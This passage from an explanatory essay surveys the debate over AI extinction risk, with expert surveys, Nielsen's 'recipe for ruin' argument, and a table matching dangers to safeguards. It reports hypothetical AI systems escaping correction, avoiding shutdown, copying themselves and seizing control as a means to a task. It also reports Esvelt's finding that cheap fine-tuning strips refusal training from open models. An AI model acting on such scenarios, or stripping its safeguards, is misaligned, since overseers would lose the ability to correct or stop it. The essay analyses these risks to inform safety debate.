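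Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told reporters that such arguments "just don't really hold water". He called them science fiction that helps AI companies recruit, NDTV reports. Other sceptics thought the real danger was people using AI against their enemies. A 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gives them some support. Its researchers concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because the systems that control them have strict safeguards, though this might change if AI became part of those systems or broke into them. In RAND's scenario for an engineered disease, people planned and carried out the attack.

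The sceptics also complained that the warnings lacked detail. Coxon admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on it. Yudkowsky and others often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to say how. The beginner can be sure because the grandmaster's superiority is well established and the rules of chess allow a win. The sceptics doubt, among other things, that a machine would have that kind of advantage over humanity.

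Detail about how AI could cause extinction is most useful for the steps that many scenarios share. Twenty separate routes to extinction with a 0.5% chance each add up to 10%, so someone could find every one far-fetched and still have reason to worry. But if all twenty require a machine to escape correction first, and the chance of that is 1%, their combined chance cannot exceed 1%. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for detail about shared steps when they say that an argument for extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

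Part of the dispute was about motives. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulations that would burden its smaller competitors. Other critics called the warnings advertising, though a company could also profit from a true warning. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the industry had set the terms of the debate and that journalists assumed the people who make a technology must know best. He has a point about expertise, since someone who trains language models well may know little about epidemics, armies or how societies recover from disasters, all of which affect the chance of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". A commercial motive explains his view less well, because he had left Google in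 2023 to speak more freely.

LeCun worries mainly about the power AI could give its owners, and he dismisses the idea of machines taking over. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate so much of the information people receive.

### Power in anyone's hands

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether a machine would go out of control. He sees the danger in the power a superintelligence would give whoever or whatever used it. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. If there is a cheap, simple way to kill most of humanity, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", machines that greatly speed up science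 may find it.

Training models to refuse dangerous requests would help only as long as every powerful model refused them. Armies and other developers would choose different requests to refuse, and users can undo the training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. A few people do want mass death. By one historian's account, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had enough nerve gas in the 1990s to kill more than four million people, but killed only dozens because it used the gas incompetently. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the skill they lack.

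The risk then depends heavily on how many groups have access. Suppose each group that has such a recipe has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. The yearly risk that at least one group uses it is 0.1% with ten groups and 63% with 10,000. This could happen even if every machine followed its instructions and nearly all the groups were peaceful.

Nielsen also answers the claim that nobody would build machines with drives of their own. He expects developers to build them because independent agents are profitable, whether as personal assistants, military robots or financial traders. He also doesn't think people would refuse to hand over power, and cites Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to launch nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were killed.

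Nielsen concludes that work on alignment may increase the danger. Training on human feedback made chatbots polite enough to sell, which helped to start the current AI race. It reduced one kind of risk but meant that many people would have dangerous abilities sooner. His conclusion depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and whether attackers would gain more from AI than defenders, and nobody knows either. He accepts that controlling a superintelligence may well be desirable, but he objects to equating control with safety.

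### What expert surveys found

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts ran the largest survey of these opinions, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 15% of those invited took part. The wording of questions about the worst outcome varied between groups of respondents.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
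|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |

The last outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Asking people to imagine a particular cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. Many of the answers were probably rough impressions, so a difference of a few percentage points between surveys may mean very little.

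In TVW's report, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises the survey as a median of about 10% "that this technology kills us all". The figure matches the median answer to the survey's question about control, but that question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. The summary therefore overstates the probability of death that researchers gave.

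Grace and colleagues also showed researchers an argument by Russell that closely matches the first three claims of the worst case, about narrow objectives, omitted goods and resistance to correction. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and only 5% said it was not a real problem. But more concrete human dangers worried the researchers more. For instance, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

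In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

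Field's result might mean that learning the arguments persuades people, or that people who are already worried read about them. Someone like LeCun could also agree with the statement that catastrophic risks deserve concern while thinking only of misuse, because it does not mention a cause.

Estimates also vary greatly depending on who is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Neither group has, or could have, a track record of predicting human extinction. AI has advanced so much since these surveys that the same people might now answer quite differently.

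### Facts, definitions and the burden of proof

Some of the disagreement disappears when researchers define their terms. LeCun's claim that machines won't want to dominate is compatible with Russell's claim that they might seek control as a means, because a coffee robot could lock a door to complete its task without wanting to dominate anyone. Byrnes and Krueger could settle much of their disagreement by writing "harm that nobody wanted" instead of "accident". Researchers would still disagree about whether designers would correct dangerous behaviour in time.

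A 2024 study by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested what divides the camps by having 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not discuss the subject at length. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Hardly anyone had changed their estimate much, though both sides had come to understand each other's arguments.

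The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap, so their disagreement was not mainly about facts that could soon be checked. Their long-term forecasts were closer. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including a major fall in population or in well-being, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

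Much of the remaining disagreement was about the burden of proof. Sceptics tended to start from humanity's survival of every earlier technology, and wanted strong evidence before moving far from a low estimate of the risk. Worried participants thought the arrival of something more capable than people was unusual enough to make that record a poor guide. Nielsen similarly suggests that people differ in how much weight they will put on simplified models and informal arguments. He compares the disagreement to one in early twentieth-century climate science, when the leading scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions from different simple models. Better models and measurements eventually settled that dispute, but a superintelligence might act in ways no model had predicted.

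A low probability of catastrophe does not by itself justify doing nothing. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, even a 0.12% chance of it means an expected loss of nearly ten million lives. A sceptic who estimates the risk at 0.12% could consistently support a good deal of safety work, but would probably reject measures that also delayed new medicines, which someone who estimates it at 20% might accept.

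### What each view implies for safeguards

The disagreement has practical effects, since safeguards against one kind of failure can be useless against another.

| Main danger | Safeguards that address it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A designer builds in a harmful aim | Laws against such systems, and control over who can train powerful models | Training produces a harmful aim that nobody wanted |
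| A user aims at harm | Refusals, checks on users, and screening of orders for dangerous materials | A system does harm that nobody asked for |
| A system pursues the wrong objective | Alignment research, monitoring, and systems that accept shutdown | A system obeys a person with a harmful aim |
| A system malfunctions | Testing, backups and human review | A system works well and pursues the wrong thing |
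| Competition pushes everyone to take risks | Regulation, liability and agreements between countries | Someone stays outside the agreement |

Some of these safeguards also conflict with each other. Anyone who shares LeCun's fear of central control has reason to publish powerful models, so that no company or government can monopolise them. But Esvelt's experiment suggests that publishing them would let people remove their safeguards. Keeping the models secret would limit misuse by outsiders but increase the power of the few who had access. Bengio has proposed avoiding part of the problem with a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. That would help if the danger comes from agents, but less if it comes from knowledge, as Nielsen fears.

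Nielsen admits he does not know what would work. He favours strengthening governments and defences outside the AI companies, and suggests asking whether a given safety project makes those companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want the engineers to be joined by historians and social scientists, who study how bad outcomes happen without anyone wanting them.

Other measures do not require people to agree about intention. Monitoring AI agents could reveal a user's fraud as well as a system's unauthorised plan. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove malice or carelessness. No company could pay for the end of humanity, so such a law would have to work by making smaller failures expensive enough that developers fixed their causes.
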